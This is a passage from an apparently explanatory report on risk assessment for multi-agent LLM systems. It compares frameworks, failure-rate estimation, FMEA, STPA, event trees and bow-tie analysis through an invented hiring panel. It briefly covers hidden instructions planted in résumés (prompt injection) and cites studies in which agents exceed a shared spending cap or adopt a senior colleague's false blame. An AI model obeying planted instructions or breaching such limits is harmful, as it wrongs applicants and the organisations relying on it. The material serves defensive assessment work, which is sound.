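5. The likelihood is 5 out of 5, because real attacks have worked and the attacker needs no access to the system.
6. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the risk is relevant and needs controls, such as filters that look for malicious instructions.

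Khoo and colleagues start with 38 risks that could apply to Researcher and keep 10, which lead to 17 controls. Some of the 10 have numbers as high as 54, but the draft register in the paper's appendix ends at 46. An assessor should therefore copy the descriptions and ignore the numbers.

ARC treats a risk as relevant only if it reaches the thresholds for both impact and likelihood. For example, the use of a compromised model scores 3 for impact but 1 for likelihood, so ARC classifies it as not relevant. The same rule would exclude a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. An organisation that uses ARC should therefore review every risk with a high impact score, however unlikely it seems.

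The likelihood scale runs from very rare to very likely, but Khoo and colleagues don't attach probabilities to the points, so an assessor has to decide what likelihood measures before scoring anything. Suppose the assessor gives a wrongful rejection by the invented hiring panel an impact of 4. If likelihood means the chance of failure per application, 3% might score 2, and Researcher's thresholds would exclude the risk. If it means the chance of at least one failure in a year, the score is 5, because 600 failures are expected.

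An assessor who copies ARC's impact scores could count a human check twice, as with the severity scores in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. For example, Khoo and colleagues give one of Researcher's risks an impact of 2 partly because a person checks the reports.

ARC's register covers several interactions between agents, including cascading errors, tampered messages, tasks given to the wrong agent, and feedback loops in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes. The last is the closest match for conformity bias. The register has no entry for agents that fail together because they share a model, so an assessor should add one from Gradient's list.

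The hazard categories also don't trace a failure through to its effect on the applicant. Biased decisions fit under discriminatory content, but if the panel overlooks a qualification, the best fit is "misrepresentation", which covers uncorrected wrong information. That category describes the mistake in the panel's output but not the lost interview. Khoo and colleagues mention hiring as a sensitive use, but an assessor has to work out what harm follows from the mistake. Engineering methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) offer more help with that step. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically.

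Two other publications can help an assessor find risks. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that earlier AI systems also had. UC Berkeley's February 2026 Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile adapts NIST's framework to agents and would suit an organisation that already uses NIST's four functions.

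### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Unit of analysis | Harm levels covered | Agent interactions | Scoring method | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | An AI system in its context | People (individuals, groups, society), organisations, ecosystems | General advice to track emergent risks | None prescribed | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation's activities involving AI | Organisation, individuals, societies; also mentions the environment | General advice to consider the whole system | Organisation sets its own criteria | Guidance |
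| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system, or several connected ones | Individuals, groups, societies | Organisation decides whether to assess connected systems together | Organisation sets its own thresholds and impact scale | Guidance |
| IMDA | A proposed use of agents | No levels; five types of risk | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion, agent sprawl, emergent behaviour | Ten factors, no formula | Guidance |
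| ARC, by Khoo and colleagues | A system's components, design and capabilities | No levels; nine hazard categories | Cascades, feedback loops, tampered messages, wrong delegation | 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, with a threshold for each | None; a research paper |

These frameworks, including the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 (2024), are guidance rather than law. Following one does not exempt an organisation from laws that apply to its system.

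The general frameworks are better for identifying who could be harmed, and the two from Singapore are better for finding what could go wrong with agents, so it makes sense to use one from each group.

### Which combination to use

For a small internal system, IMDA's factors and ARC's register should usually be enough. The owner of the invented marketing panel could answer IMDA's ten questions, pick the ARC entries that match what the agents can do, and add monoculture collapse from Gradient's list. The owner should then write at least one line each for the organisation, individuals and society, even if only to record that nobody outside the firm sees a plan until a manager has approved it. If the owner can't honestly write that, the system needs a fuller assessment.

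For a public-facing system, ISO/IEC 42005 is a better starting point because it begins with the people affected. The assessor can use Gradient's six failure modes and ARC's register to find failures, and IMDA's factors to check what would make them worse. The organisation will also need a way to connect the results to its other risks. If it already uses ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 will fit most easily. Otherwise, NIST's framework covers much of the same material and, unlike the ISO standards, is free. If the system makes decisions about people's jobs, benefits or treatment, the organisation may also need an assessment based on those people's legal rights.

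The term "public-facing" can be misleading, though. Applicants never log in to the hiring panel, and the employer's IT department might well list it as an internal tool, but it needs the fuller combination because it decides whether 20,000 outsiders a year get an interview. A chatbot that anyone can use on the employer's website may not need it if it only gives out the office's opening hours.

An internal system can also come to involve people outside the organisation later. ISO/IEC's final draft advises organisations to consider reassessing a system when its intended use, users, complexity or surroundings change, and to do so before making the change. If the consulting firm wanted its marketing agents to buy advertising directly for clients, it would have to move to the fuller assessment before giving the agents access to the money.

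## Estimating how often the system will fail

ARC uses a likelihood score from 1 to 5, and IMDA lists conditions that make failure more likely. But an assessor needs a rate to estimate how many applicants will wrongly lose an interview. To calculate one, the assessor must decide what counts as a failure and what counts as a chance to fail. Suppose the invented hiring panel wrongly rejects 12 applicants in a test of 400 applications, a failure rate of 3%. If only 100 of the 400 deserved an interview, the panel wrongly rejected 12% of those 100. The assessor should multiply the 20,000 applications a year by the 3%, because the 12% applies only to applicants who deserved an interview.

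### A metric for each failure mode

Reid and colleagues suggest several measurements for each of their six failure modes. The table lists one for each, mostly from their hypothetical cases.

| Failure mode | Metric | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Error rate for each number format | Give the forecasting agent figures written as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00", and count the misreadings |
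| Inter-agent communication failures | How often the receiving agent asks what an ambiguous term means | Send messages with words like "stable" and check the replies |
| Monoculture collapse | Similarity of the agents' answers | Give five fraud-detection agents the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud |
| Conformity bias | How often agents abandon a correct answer when the majority is wrong | Record each agent's answer before and after it sees the others |
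| Deficient theory of mind | Share of wrong predictions about other agents' next actions | Have each agent write a one-sentence forecast before it acts, then compare the forecasts with the logs |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Frequency of split orders while each agent still meets its own target | Simulate several months of purchasing |

Similar answers are only a warning sign, because five agents that all spot a fraud agree as much as five that all miss it. So the assessor should also count how often all five are wrong on the same case. If each agent independently missed 10% of frauds, all five would miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If 4 in every 100 frauds get past all five, the agents almost certainly share a weakness.

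For the hiring panel, the assessor can tell conformity from a shared weakness by saving each agent's verdict before it sees the others' comments. In all 12 wrongful rejections in the hypothetical test, three agents initially accepted the applicant but changed their verdicts after seeing the fourth agent's comments, so conformity is the likely cause.

Someone also has to look for the failures, because runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues suggest having a separate LLM judge read the logs, after checking the judge against a sample that people have labelled. They advise repeating this check whenever the tasks, the agents' models, the connections between agents or the judge change. *MAESTRO* also found that LLM judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the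 same response and the same correct answer.

Judges' errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the panel's wrongful rejections but also flags 5% of its sound decisions. In the 400 test applications, it would flag about 11 wrongful rejections and 19 sound decisions. The apparent failure rate would be 7.5%, more than twice the true rate.

### Four stages of testing

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each of which exposes more people to possible harm than the one before. The invented employer could do this as follows:

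1. In simulations, the agents screen made-up applications. Developers can plant mistakes, cut off messages or change the order in which agents comment.
2. In a sandbox, the agents screen real applications from previous years with the email system disconnected. The 400 test files belong here.
3. In a pilot, one department uses the panel for new applications, and a recruiter judges every applicant separately before any rejection goes out.
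4. In full deployment, the panel screens everyone, and recruiters keep rereading a random sample of the rejections.

The random sample is necessary because the employer can't rely on complaints. A rejected applicant can't know that the panel overlooked a qualification.

If the results of two stages disagree, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further. For example, a failure rate of 3% in the sandbox and 8% in the pilot might mean that this year's applications are harder to read. They also warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. The employer should therefore record the panel's verdict before the recruiter corrects it, so that the recruiter's corrections don't affect the measured failure rate.

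The agents in a test should have the same set-up as the agents in deployment. Reid and colleagues say that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so the employer shouldn't assume that the 3% still applies after an update.

LLM agents can also give different answers to the same input, which is a reason to run each test more than once. But running 40 applications ten times each is less informative than running 400 different ones. If the panel misreads an unusual degree certificate once, it will probably misread it on most of the other nine runs too.

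### What 400 test files can establish

Another 400 applications might have produced 8 wrongful rejections or 17, even with the same agents. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from this luck of the draw. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions and works well when failures are few. For a measured rate p in m tests, its limits are:

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

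For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and m = 400, the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or from about 340 to 1,040 wrongful rejections a year. If the employer tested 1,600 applications and found 48 failures, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would narrow to between 2.3% and 4.0%.

A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of 400 successes in a row is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%, so 400 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.75% at the usual 95% level. At 20,000 applications a year, that rate would mean 150 wrongful rejections. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To show that the panel wrongly rejects no more than 20 people a year, or 0.1%, the employer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

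Both calculations treat the test files as a random sample of the applications the panel will receive. They don't account for the possibility that next year's applicants or the agents' working conditions will differ.

### Choosing a safety factor

To allow for such differences, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate p from a simulation by a safety factor n. They recommend a small n for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for complex real-world conditions, but don't suggest values. If the invented employer chooses n = 2, it should plan for a failure rate of 6%, or 1,200 wrongful rejections a year.

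The best justification for a value of n would be a record of how earlier test results compared with deployment. Suppose a previous version of the panel wrongly rejected 8 of 400 test applicants and 16 of 400 real ones. The ratio is 2, but with so few failures the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.9 to 4.6.

A known gap in the test can also justify a value of n. Suppose the 400 files contained no scanned documents, which make up a fifth of real applications, and the panel fails on 15% of scans. The overall rate would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%, so n would be 1.8. But an employer that knows this much about scans would do better to add them to the test and use n for what it doesn't know.

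Without evidence like this, n = 2 is a guess, and not an especially cautious one. It doubles the measured rate of 3% to a planning rate of 6%, which is only slightly above the confidence interval's upper limit of 5.2%. If the true rate under test conditions is 5.2%, the planning rate leaves almost no allowance for worse conditions in deployment. The employer could instead double the upper limit, which gives 10.4%, or 2,080 people. This may be too pessimistic, since it assumes both that the test understated the failure rate and that the system will fail more often in deployment than under test conditions.

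The choice of n can also reverse a decision. If recruiters used to reject 5% of applicants wrongly, a panel with a 3% rate looks better, and one with a 6% rate looks worse. The employer should present both figures to whoever makes the decision and explain that the second contains an assumption. Otherwise, the employer might keep a worse process because of an unmeasured figure.

If the test finds no failures, doubling the observed rate still gives 0. The assessor could instead double the upper limit of 0.75%, which gives 1.5%, or 300 people a year. But this works only for failures that the test could have revealed. Suppose some applicants hide instructions to the agents in their résumés, but none of the test files contains any. The 400 runs then show nothing about how the panel responds to such instructions, and more runs without them wouldn't help. The assessor has to think of the possibility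 first, perhaps with the help of ARC's register, and then test for it.

Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail, for problems that are too rare to find in ordinary runs. Suppose testers plant a confident mistake by one agent in 100 applications, and the other three agents adopt it in 30. The chance of failure once an agent has made such a mistake is then 30%. If agents make one in 10% of ordinary applications, the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. An assessor who used the 30% directly would predict 6,000 wrongful rejections a year instead of 600. The 3% estimate is right only if the planted mistakes are about as persuasive as real ones. For attacks, there may be no stable equivalent of the 10%, because attackers are likely to repeat whatever works.

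### Five kinds of validity

A precise failure rate can still be the wrong one to use. Reid and colleagues build partly on work by Salaudeen and colleagues to describe five kinds of validity that help an assessor check whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases. Checking for it keeps an assessor from mistaking success on easy cases for success in general. If every test applicant has an unbroken career and a degree from a local university, the 3% figure is weak evidence of how often the system will fail for people who took five years off work or qualified abroad.

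Construct validity means that the test measures what the assessor cares about. Reid and colleagues give the example of judging coordination by counting messages that express agreement, which would give a high score to agents that agree on a mistake.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four multi-agent designs. It reports that agents working independently, with no check on their combined output, amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, but an assessor might misread it as 17 times as many failed tasks. In the paper's comparison of the shares of tasks that fail, the multi-agent systems' rates are only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

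A failure count can also combine unrelated problems. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, examined the incorrect outputs of a system called AgentVerse on maths problems and found that 57% had no final answer because of a formatting error. If the hiring software recorded a missing answer as a rejection, many of its "wrongful rejections" could have the same cause, and measures against conformity wouldn't fix them.

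Criterion validity means that the results agree with a trusted standard or predict real outcomes. Checking it guards against relying on a score unrelated to performance in deployment. The invented employer can compare its test rate with the pilot, where recruiters judge each applicant separately, although recruiters make mistakes too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by contrast, leaves out criterion validity because loss of control has no established gold-standard measures.

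A failure rate has external validity if it holds in other settings. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that a rate can transfer badly. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, using the same tools and prompts and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator failed on 37% of tasks on average, compared with 65% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the same team design failed on 72%, compared with 43% for a single agent. Their statistical model picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for forecasting a failure rate.

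Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test's results. It is meant to prevent an organisation from using a test to justify more than the results support. If the employer removed its recruiters' checks because of the 3%, and the test had missed a serious failure mode, the test would have contributed to the harm. An assessor can reduce this danger by recording which decisions the results can support. The test in this invented example might justify a supervised pilot, but not sending rejections to 20,000 people unchecked.

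### Failure rates in published studies

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups: system design problems, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied it to records of agents handling IT incidents because a single success rate doesn't show where a system fails or how to fix it.

A MAST label doesn't necessarily mean the task failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label agents' investigations and found that Gemini-3-Flash often repeated steps whether or not it succeeded. The rates in the two groups were 71% and 59%. Some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem, so an assessor who counted every repeated step as a failure would overstate the risk.

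In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate questions from eight existing datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. About 49% of the runs (3,543 of 7,300) ended with the wrong answer. The researchers used LLMs to label the 3,211 failed runs that had lasted more than one round, and compared the labels with human judgements on a sample of 200. Agreement was good, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed labels.

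In 94.9% of these failed debates, the agents did not recover from a mistake or accept a correction. This is a share of failed debates, not of all debates. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Premature consensus, where agents agree before they have checked the evidence, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

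The invented employer therefore has good reason to examine how its agents reach agreement. Adding more agents may not help, since Pitre and colleagues found no significant reduction in failures when they increased the group from three agents to seven. But giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

Pitre and colleagues also counted how often an agent in the minority started with the correct answer but failed to change the group's decision. This happened in 1.8% of runs on medical questions and 28.8% of runs on ethics questions. The hiring panel's decisions don't closely resemble either kind of question, so the employer has no good reason to use either figure, or their average, as its own rate.

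The study has other limits as an estimate of deployment rates. It used benchmark questions and open-weight models, some of them small, and Pitre and colleagues say that it doesn't fully cover long tasks, heavy tool use, or agents that interact mainly through files and memory. Nobody depended on the answers, and the study counted a wrong diagnosis the same as a wrong trivia answer. The employer could still apply the method to its own applications by recording each agent's first verdict and counting how often the final decision goes against a correct minority.

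## Tracing a failure to the people and organisations it reaches

The hypothetical employer measured a failure rate of 3% and applied a safety factor of two, so it plans for 1,200 wrongful rejections a year. That figure counts only the panel's verdicts, and a recruiter might reread some of the applications before the rejection emails go out. The applicants who do get an email won't all lose the same thing.

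Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long traced the consequences of failures, and four of their methods suit the hiring panel. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists what can go wrong at each step and what would follow. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers unsafe situations that can arise even when no part is faulty. An event tree follows one failure forward to its possible outcomes, and a bow-tie diagram shows causes, outcomes and safeguards together.

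### Listing failures step by step

In FMEA, an analyst lists the steps of a process and writes down how each could fail, what effect that would have, what would cause it and how anyone would notice. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how the analyst then gives scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the analyst deals with the highest numbers first. Part of an FMEA for the hiring panel might look like this, with invented scores:

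| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the application | It overlooks a qualification | It writes a wrong comment | 3 | 6 | 8 | 144 |
| The agents read each other's comments | Three agents adopt the mistake | The panel rejects a suitable applicant | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |
| The software sends the email | It picks the wrong address | A stranger learns about the rejection | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

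Here, a detection score of 10 means the failure is very hard to notice. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in the opposite direction, from least to most likely to be detected, but then adding a good check would raise the risk priority number.

The "effect" column is the useful one for tracing harm. In the first row, the entry stops too early, at a wrong comment, which is the last thing the agent itself produces. The assessor should continue tracing the effect until it reaches a person or an organisation. The risk priority number is less helpful because 315 is neither a probability nor a number of people, and multiplying scores also has more general problems.

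*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by adding the signals that would reveal each failure. It also includes human and organisational conditions, such as unclear escalation paths and automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output), because these affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. An FMEA of the hiring panel would therefore include a row for a recruiter who approves rejections without reading the applications.

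### Harm without a faulty agent

Suppose that in a variation on the invented panel, each agent has a different task. An applicant with eight years' experience once took time off to care for a parent, and the dates of one of her earlier jobs are unclear. The history agent marks that job as unconfirmed, as its instructions require. The summary agent has instructions to include only confirmed experience, so it leaves the job out. The other two agents see only three years' experience in the summary, below the advertised minimum of five, and reject her.

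All four agents did what the employer told them, but nobody, human or agent, had the job of asking the applicant about the dates. An FMEA that goes through the agents one at a time would probably miss this. It might have a row for a history agent that overlooks an unclear date and another for a summary agent that includes an unconfirmed job, but neither happened.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in general, that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces the idea to Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. In her account, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

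*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 widely used code repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within a single component. The study covered only software faults, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs when everything works as intended. But its finding is a reason to be suspicious of an FMEA in which every effect stays inside one agent.

Analysts can also apply FMEA to processes and interactions instead of going agent by agent. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model used by artists. They examined how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with other models in a product, and how artists use it. This way, they found a broad range of failures and hazards, including social and ethical ones that neither method was designed to find.

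An assessor could likewise add a row to the FMEA for the handover between the history agent and the summary agent, but would have to think of it first. Rismani and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that when a method divides a system into parts, its user has to imagine how the parts will interact.

### What STPA adds, and what it costs

STPA begins with the losses people want to avoid. For the hiring panel, one loss would be a suitable applicant missing an interview. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes this as a hierarchy in which each controller constrains the process below it and gets feedback from that process. Senior managers set limits for the recruiters, the recruiters configure the panel, and the panel changes the status of applications. In the variation with the missing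 dates, the drawing would show that the panel gets no information from applicants after they apply.

The analyst next goes through each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "reject the applicant", these could be:

- The panel doesn't reject someone it has ruled out, and the person turns down another job while waiting for an answer.
- The panel rejects someone suitable.
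- The panel rejects someone before a certificate that they promised to send has arrived.
- The panel goes on rejecting people under the old criteria after the requirements for the job have changed.

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. The analyst could discover the missing question in the variation at this step, or when considering "ask the applicant" as a control action and finding that nobody performs it. The main advantage over examining each agent separately is that the analyst looks for missing actions as well as failing parts.

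STPA doesn't estimate likelihood. It can reveal that nobody asks about unclear dates, but the employer would still have to count how many applications have them and how many the panel rejects as a result.

STPA also takes time, though perhaps not much more than FMEA. In Rismani and colleagues' text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis with either method. The three FMEAs and three STPAs therefore took about 60 to 72 hours, on top of workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight experts. The researchers don't consider these full analyses, and warn that the results can differ drastically depending on the scope. For example, an analysis of only the four hiring agents would leave out the recruiter.

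In the earlier interview study, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of the two methods. The interviews suggested that both could give risk assessments a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the cost of STPA as the main obstacle to using it, and describes a tool that uses an LLM for part of the work. The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself and found new hazards, such as sending out a report with unresolved validation errors. An assessor using such a tool on the hiring panel would be wise to choose one with a different base model from the panel's, because a tool with the same model might overlook the same things as the panel.

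STPA seems worth the effort for the hiring panel because it makes decisions about thousands of people outside the organisation. An FMEA with a row for each handover is probably enough for the invented marketing panel because all its plans go to a manager.

### Following wrongful rejections through an event tree

FMEA and STPA help analysts identify failures and their possible consequences, and event trees add numbers to this analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an event tree as a map of the outcomes that could follow a single initiating event, with a branch wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), nuclear engineers use event trees for accidents such as a loss of coolant and include the operators' actions as well as the safety systems.

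For the hiring panel, the initiating event is a wrong verdict, and the safeguard is a check on the verdict before the rejection email goes out. Suppose a recruiter who rereads the panel's rejections catches 25% of the wrongful ones. Of the 1,200 wrongful rejections the employer plans for, the recruiter would stop 300, and 900 would go out.

The employer might prefer a cheaper check, such as a fifth LLM agent that reviews the panel's verdicts. Suppose this agent runs on the same base model as the panel and catches only 5%.

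| Check before the email (invented) | Wrongful rejections caught | Wrongful rejections sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,200 |
| A recruiter who catches 25% | 300 | 900 |
| A checking agent that catches 5% | 60 | 1,140 |

The checking agent might do much better in a demonstration, where it might catch 60% of the obvious mistakes that testers planted in the verdicts. But the panel's own mistakes are ones that its base model tends to make, and the checking agent shares that tendency. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) includes common cause analysis in its overview of safety methods, alongside FMEA and event trees, because one cause can defeat several safeguards at once.

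The employer therefore has to measure the catch rate on mistakes the panel actually makes, and it may have few of them. If the recruiter reread the 12 wrongful rejections from the test of 400 applications and caught 3, the catch rate would be 25%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from 9% to 53%. Between about 560 and 1,090 of the 1,200 wrongful rejections could still go out. The assessor should present that range with the estimate of 900.

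Each outcome in the tree affects different people. The employer loses some of the recruiter's time to the 300 intercepted rejections, which may also delay a few interviews. When the 900 rejections go out, applicants miss out on interviews and the employer misses out on suitable candidates.

Event trees work well here because everyone can agree on what happens after a verdict. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people often dispute both the numbers and the structure of the scenario for catastrophic AI risks, so a neat tree could make those risks seem better understood than they are.

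### Why catch rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the employer uses both checks, with the checking agent reviewing whatever the recruiter lets through. It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates and get 1,200 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 855. This is correct only if the checking agent catches 5% of the rejections that the recruiter missed, and the 5% was measured on all of them. The right calculation is:

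rejections sent = 1,200 × (1 − share the recruiter catches) × (1 − share of the recruiter's misses that the agent catches)

The last share could be higher or lower than 5%. If the recruiter also catches all 60 of the mistakes that the agent can catch, the agent adds nothing and 900 rejections go out. If the recruiter catches none of those 60, 840 go out.

The error is small with weak checks like these, but much larger when the checks look strong. Suppose the employer has three checks that each catch 90% of wrongful rejections. Multiplying the miss rates gives 1,200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.2 wrongful rejections a year. But if all three checks miss the same 10%, the employer sends 120 a year, a hundred times the estimate.

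LLM checks are likely to share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and also more often if both were individually accurate. A more accurate checking agent from another company may therefore still make mistakes that correlate with the panel's.

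Repeating the same check can also add little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic verifier that marked eight answers to each question, all from the same small language model. The verifier's mistakes within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53. The usual formula for the number of independent samples that *k* correlated ones are worth is:

effective sample size = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

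Eight answers with a correlation of 0.53 are therefore equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers. The figure is specific to one model and one verifier, and the correlation was close to zero for some simple formatting problems. But an employer whose checking agent reviewed each verdict eight times would have no reason to count the reviews as eight separate checks.

A human check can also share a weakness with an LLM. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for planted flaws in chains of reasoning, and both found omissions harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. This is worrying for the hiring panel, whose typical mistake is to overlook a qualification. A recruiter who reads the original application is more likely to notice a degree the panel overlooked than one who reads only the panel's comments, which won't mention it.

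The employer can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same set of wrongful rejections and counting how many each catches alone, how many both catch, and how many neither catches. The employer should use the last count in the rest of the tree.

### Causes and safeguards in one diagram

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a fault tree joined to an event tree. A fault tree works backwards from the event and shows which causes are enough on their own and which must occur together. For the hiring panel, a wrongful rejection could happen because one agent makes a mistake and the other three adopt it, or because all four misread the same certificate.

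The diagram also shows the safeguards, or barriers. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) distinguishes preventive barriers, which keep the causes from leading to the event, from mitigative barriers, which limit the damage afterwards. Analysts can add escalation factors, conditions that weaken a barrier. For example, a graduate recruitment deadline weakens the hiring panel as a barrier, because a recruiter who has to read a thousand rejections by morning will probably catch fewer than 25%.

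In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use a causal model with much the same structure. It runs from risk factors to failure modes to consequences, with prevention controls before the failure mode and recovery controls after it. They add assurance activities, which test whether the controls work, and foundational controls, which provide what the other controls need, such as logs.

| Bow-tie diagram | Reid and colleagues' model | Hiring panel (invented) |
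|---|---|---|
| Causes | Risk factors | The agents share a base model and see each other's comments |
| Preventive barriers | Prevention controls | Each agent records a verdict before it sees the comments |
| Unwanted event | Failure mode | The agents adopt one agent's mistake and reject a suitable applicant |
| Mitigative barriers | Recovery controls | A recruiter rereads rejections before the emails go out |
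| Consequences | Consequences | The applicant loses an interview |
| No separate place | Assurance activities | The employer slips known mistakes into the recruiter's pile to see how many the recruiter catches |
| No separate place | Foundational controls | The software keeps every agent's first verdict |

A bow-tie doesn't exactly match Reid and colleagues' model, because it has one event in the middle, whereas in their model one risk factor can lead to several failure modes and one control can address more than one of them. In the hiring panel, for example, a shared base model could be a cause on the left of the bow-tie and also the reason that a checking agent fails on the right. A reader who looked at each barrier separately could easily miss the connection, so the assessor should mark every barrier that depends on the same model, person or data.

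The assessor also has to choose the event in the middle carefully. The recruiter's check belongs on the right if that event is the panel's wrong verdict, and on the left if it is the rejection email. Either event works, but a team that switches between them might count that check twice.

Bow-ties are quick to explain to people who know the system but not the method. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers had developers of agentic AI products fill one in. Each developer put a risk in the middle, listed its causes and explained how each related to the agent, then added controls and consequences. The developers chose risks they had already tried to reduce, which suited the interviews but would be a poor way to find new risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that STPA, unlike bow-tie analysis, treats interactions between components as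 possible causes. The employer could use STPA to find the missing question about dates, then add it as a cause on the left of a bow-tie.

### How far failures travelled in EAIR's simulations

The catch rates for the hiring panel are invented, but *EAIR* reports some measured in simulated workplaces. The paper, by researchers at LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, follows failures between agents from where they arise to the end of the workflow.

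*EAIR* defines an interaction risk as "the possibility of a material property violation to which an interaction contributes". A "property" is a condition the organisation needs to maintain, such as a spending cap or a limit on who can see a file. To count a failure, the researchers have to identify where the agents interacted, show how the interaction contributed to the violation, show that the property no longer held at the relevant endpoint, and cite the steps in the record that prove it. If the record has too little evidence, they leave the case unassessed and don't count it as safe.

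If one agent invents a figure and another repeats it word for word, with its source and caveats, *EAIR* treats this as one agent's failure, because passing on a mistake isn't enough to make it an interaction failure. It becomes one if, for example, the second agent drops the caveats and somebody then relies on the figure.

The researchers take six measurements in each run. Applied to the hiring panel with a recruiter, they would look like this:

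| Measurement in *EAIR* | Hiring panel (invented) |
|---|---|
| Structural opportunity: the workflow contains the risky interaction | The agents see each other's comments on all 20,000 applications |
| Process anomaly: something goes wrong along the way | The panel reaches 1,200 wrong verdicts |
| Interception: a later step stops the failure | The recruiter catches 300 |
| Realised risk: the property no longer holds at the chosen endpoint | 900 suitable applicants remain rejected |
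| Terminal harm: the failure reaches a final decision or an outsider | 900 emails go out |
| Task utility: the workflow still does its job | The employer fills its vacancies |

*EAIR* lists 13 interaction risks, and the researchers built simulated workflows for five of them. They tested each of the five on ten models from a pool covering seven vendors, and analysed 1,158 runs. The total includes 48 runs from a follow-up experiment and 90 comparison runs in which an agent working alone reviewed a contract.

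| Simulated workflow | Failures between agents | What reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer. Each can approve $20, but the customer's total must stay within $40 a quarter. | In 47 of 60 runs, individually permitted payments exceeded the shared cap | The same 47, since the money had gone |
| A reviewer investigates an outage after a colleague wrongly blames a supplier | The reviewer blamed the supplier in 24 of 120 runs if the colleague was a powerful vice-president, and in 2 of 120 if the colleague was an intern | The same, in the official report |
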